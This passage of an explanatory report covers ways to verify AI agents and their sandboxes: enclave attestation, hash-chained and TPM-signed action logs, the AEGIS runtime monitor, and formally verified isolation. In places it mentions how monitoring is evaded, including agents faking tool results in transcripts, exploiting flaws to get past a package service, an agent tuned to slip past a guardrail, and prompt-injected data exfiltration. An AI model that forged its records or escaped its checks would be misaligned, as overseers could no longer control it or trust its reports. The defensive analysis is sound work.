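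The proof depends on Amazon, whose hypervisor measures the code and protects the keys. It also depends on services outside the enclave, which in the experiments included both the agent's model and Llama Guard. The report could therefore show that the wrapper sent the right request, but not which model answered it.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest company can also test its agent against it repeatedly until the agent gets past. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached.

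The design fits a chatbot better than a coding agent. An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest that companies load only prompts, which can't execute. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) similarly advises treating the compromise of any component in an enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave. The developer's agent has to run commands, so its shell would need a separate sandbox, which the vendor would also have to attest.

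A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. It shows mathematically that a program ran correctly, without revealing the program's private data. Bicakci thinks these proofs still require far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Bicakci designed a system for public agencies that use a model to assess grant applications. It signs a single record linking the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An evaluator could adapt this to containment tests by signing the measurement of the sandbox, the test script and the outcome together. Readers could then confirm that the published result came from that sandbox. As in the grant system, the signature would not show that the test was a good one.

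### A signed log with three entries

An attestation covers the start of a program, but a customer may also want a record of what the agent then did. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, whereas real ones are much longer:

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ran the login tests | 0000 | 7c1e |
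| 2 | Opened the file with the database password | 7c1e | b49a |
| 3 | Edited the login code | b49a | 2f60 |

Suppose someone at the vendor tries to hide the second action by changing it to "Opened the login code". The hash of entry 2 is then no longer b49a, so it doesn't match the value stored in entry 3. If each entry is digitally signed, the person also needs the signing key to replace one.

Because the vendor has that key, it can rewrite entry 2, calculate new hashes for entries 2 and 3, and sign both again, and the new chain will be consistent. It can also delete entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. The developer can detect both changes if she has already received the hash 2f60, so a vendor that wants a credible log should regularly send the newest hash to its customers or to an independent party. This takes few resources and needs no special hardware.

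Signing a log doesn't help if the log was false from the start, because a signature shows only which key signed an entry. The vendor's software might never have recorded that the agent opened the password file, or an agent that had taken over the harness might have recorded a harmless action instead. During the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents faked tool results in their own transcripts.

### Tying action records to hardware

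Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, says the weakness of such logs is that "the witness is also the suspect". He compares them to an aircraft crew's logbook, and wants to add something more like a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

In his design, the agent's software writes a signed record of each action, who authorised it and its outcome. A TPM then signs a report that contains its measurements of the machine, a fresh nonce and a hash of the outcome. The verifier uses the record to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the hardware report to classify the machine as attested, contested (the measurements don't match the expected software) or expired (the evidence is out of date).

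The most useful combination is "authorised, contested", in which the log records a properly approved action but the hardware measurements show that the machine was not running the software the operator claims.

Sokolov tested four cases:

| What changed | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Attested |
| The measurement that stood in for the model | Contested |
| The nonce, with an old report replayed | Expired |
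| The recorded outcome, under a valid report | Rejected |

These tests demonstrate a protocol, with one run per case. The TPM was a software emulator, the action record was artificial, and a short tag replaced a real model's hash. Sokolov later sent similar evidence through Veraison, which approved the good report and rejected a swapped outcome and a damaged signature. That test exposed the missing nonce check, and it also used an emulated TPM.

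In the Veraison test, Sokolov put the hash of the outcome into a register and gave Veraison a reference value that already included that hash. An operator can't calculate such a value before the agent has acted, so in practice each action would need a new reference value from someone the customer trusts. Sokolov's first design avoids this problem by placing the outcome next to the nonce in the signed report.

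In both versions, the chip signs whatever hash the software gives it. The signature makes it hard to replace the outcome later, but a compromised program could still supply a false one before signing. An auditor also cannot check the outcome by rerunning the model, because models usually generate text partly at random.

### AEGIS: checking behaviour against a job

Most attestation concerns the identity of software. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to an agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is for shared research supercomputers, where an agent works with its user's full permissions. If a hidden instruction in a data file redirects the agent, the agent still passes every password and permission check. Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity in general authenticates a running process without guaranteeing what that process will do next.

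AEGIS compares what the agent does with what its job requires:

1. Before the job starts, the user writes a profile of permitted folders, network addresses, tools and amounts of data. A language model can also draft the profile from the task description. AEGIS signs it and ties it to the job's number.
2. A collector on each machine uses probes in the kernel to record when the agent opens files, transfers data, connects to a server or starts a program.
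3. Every second, the collector sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.
4. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, pauses it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The verifier keeps its decisions in a hash-chained log.

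Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each on one machine. AEGIS detected all 12, typically half a second after the attack began, mostly because the attacks started halfway through a one-second interval. By the time AEGIS detected an attack, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine. AEGIS is therefore better at limiting the theft of a large research dataset than at protecting a password or a cloud access key, which can fit in that many bytes.

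In a separate simulation, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when its optional list of known malicious phrases was off, which is the default. Strict sandboxing, as Li and colleagues modelled it, detected two of the four. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions. If those actions were representative and independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, which would be far too high for a system that can end a job automatically.

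The verifier used about 0.04% of the machine's processing capacity. The probes slowed programs that only opened or read files by 24% to 28%, but they should slow ordinary work much less.

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler can be trusted. It therefore suits a computing centre that trusts its own machines and wants to monitor its users' agents. It offers little to an outsider who doubts the centre, because whoever controls the kernel can feed the collector false events. Hardware attestation could help such an outsider by showing which kernel and collector the machine started. Profiles that permit too much would still be a problem, and Li and colleagues say that high-assurance uses still need people to review the profiles.

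### Proving what software guarantees

Attestation identifies software but does not show that it works correctly. Formal verification can provide evidence that it does. Engineers write an exact specification of what the software must do, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, not just the inputs someone tested. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

*Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) gives a small example of formal proof, applied to a sandbox called LFI. LFI checks a program's instructions before running it and accepts only those on a list. Earlier versions had bugs because the developers had not realised that some permitted instructions could change the processor's registers in unexpected ways. A proof now shows that no program the checker accepts can read outside its own region of memory.

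seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, and its proofs are the best-known example of verified isolation. They show that the kernel behaves as specified and, in some configurations, that it prevents one compartment from reading another's secrets. seL4 notes that not every property holds on every processor and configuration, so a buyer has to check the exact version.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about the limits. The confidentiality proof covers the places where the kernel stores data, but not timing channels, the covert channels in which one program learns something by measuring how long operations take. Software can't always close them, because some processors give the kernel no way to clear all their internal state between programs. On supported processors, an automatic tool checks the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But Trustworthy Systems,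 the research group behind seL4, has warned that faults may remain in cache handling, hand-written assembly code and boot code, which people review by hand.

A coding agent's tools are built for Linux, so an operator would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The proofs would then support the separation between virtual machines, but they would not rule out bugs in Linux itself.

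### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon brought this kind of proof to a large commercial cloud with its Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, engineers moved the part of the hypervisor that enforces isolation into a separate, much smaller component. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must use the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data.

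The proof of confidentiality uses an idea called noninterference. Suppose two machines have the same public data but different secrets, so an observer can't tell them apart. After any step, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart:

if A ~ B, then step(A) ~ step(B)

Here ~ means "looks the same to the observer". A program that sets a public value to 1 whenever the secret is 1 breaks this rule, because the two machines then look different and the observer can work out the secret. The engine's proof makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

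Mulligan (2025) announced the work in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025 and wrote that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations". The models and proofs then took up about 260,000 lines. By the following summer the total was 330,000 lines, and Amazon described the coverage more narrowly. Chong, Dockins and colleagues write that the proofs covered the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions and part of the error handling. The proofs did not yet cover managing attached devices or handling virtual interrupts.

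InfoQ (2026) describes the result as "mathematically proven isolation" between virtual machines, without mentioning that the proofs omit device handling. This omission is important because gVisor's developers, among others, regard device handling as one of the more complex parts of virtualisation. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs also assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Customers who can't inspect them have to rely on Amazon's account.

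This is still much stronger evidence than most hypervisors have. How much it helps the developer depends on the vendor's design. If each customer's agent has its own virtual machine on a Graviton5 server, the proofs support the claim that one agent can't read another's memory. If the vendor puts many customers' containers in one virtual machine, the containers share a kernel that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also don't cover what an agent sends over a network connection it is allowed to use, whichever design the vendor chooses.

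### Checking Cedar policies

Formal methods can also check the rules that a gateway applies to tool calls. Cedar is a policy language designed to be simple enough for software to translate a set of policies into logical formulas. An automatic solver can then search for any request that would break a stated property.

Suppose the developer's company wants to be certain that no agent can delete customer accounts. The solver searches for a combination of caller, tool and arguments that the policies permit and that deletes an account. If it finds one, the company has an example of the mistake. If it proves that none exists, the policies block every request that would delete an account, including those no tester would have thought of.

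The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In the refund example, it would show that "less than $500" and "$500 or less" differ on a refund of exactly $500. The company would learn this only if it had written down both versions, because the solver has no other information about what the company meant.

The result also assumes that the gateway applies the rules as the formulas describe them, that every request goes through the gateway, and that the information in the request is true. Even a provably correct row limit doesn't stop an agent from making many small calls.

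### What the evidence leaves open

Hardware flaws undermine attestation most directly. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce valid reports for software that never ran, and researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors more than once. Sokolov leaves physical attacks out of his threat model, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the hardware's attestation is sound. These assumptions are common, but they are harder to justify when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator can open the server. A customer might reasonably accept them if the vendor rents its machines from a large cloud provider, and be more careful if the vendor owns the hardware.

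Software can also change after the hardware measures it. If an agent exploits a bug an hour after start-up, the program in memory behaves differently, but the start-up measurement stays the same. A new nonce proves only that the report is recent, even if the measurement in it is old. OpenAI's package service would probably have passed a start-up attestation in early July 2026, since agents got through it by using unknown flaws in the approved software. Operators can limit this problem by restarting sandboxes often and monitoring them while they run.

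A mistaken policy still produces a valid hash. If a configuration accidentally leaves the network on, attestation will confirm that the sandbox started with internet access. To find the mistake, someone has to read the settings behind the hash or test a sandbox with the same measurement.

The evidence also covers only what the hardware measured or the proof described. For the developer's agent, that usually excludes the model on its provider's servers, tools that run elsewhere and the customer database. If the agent sends her source code to a permitted server, the vendor can prove that the approved proxy allowed the transfer, but that doesn't undo the leak.

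She should therefore ask the vendor which components its attestation covers, who calculated the reference values, and whether it will send her the newest hash of the agent's log. If the attestation covers the virtual machine but not the proxy, her own connection test is better evidence about the network.
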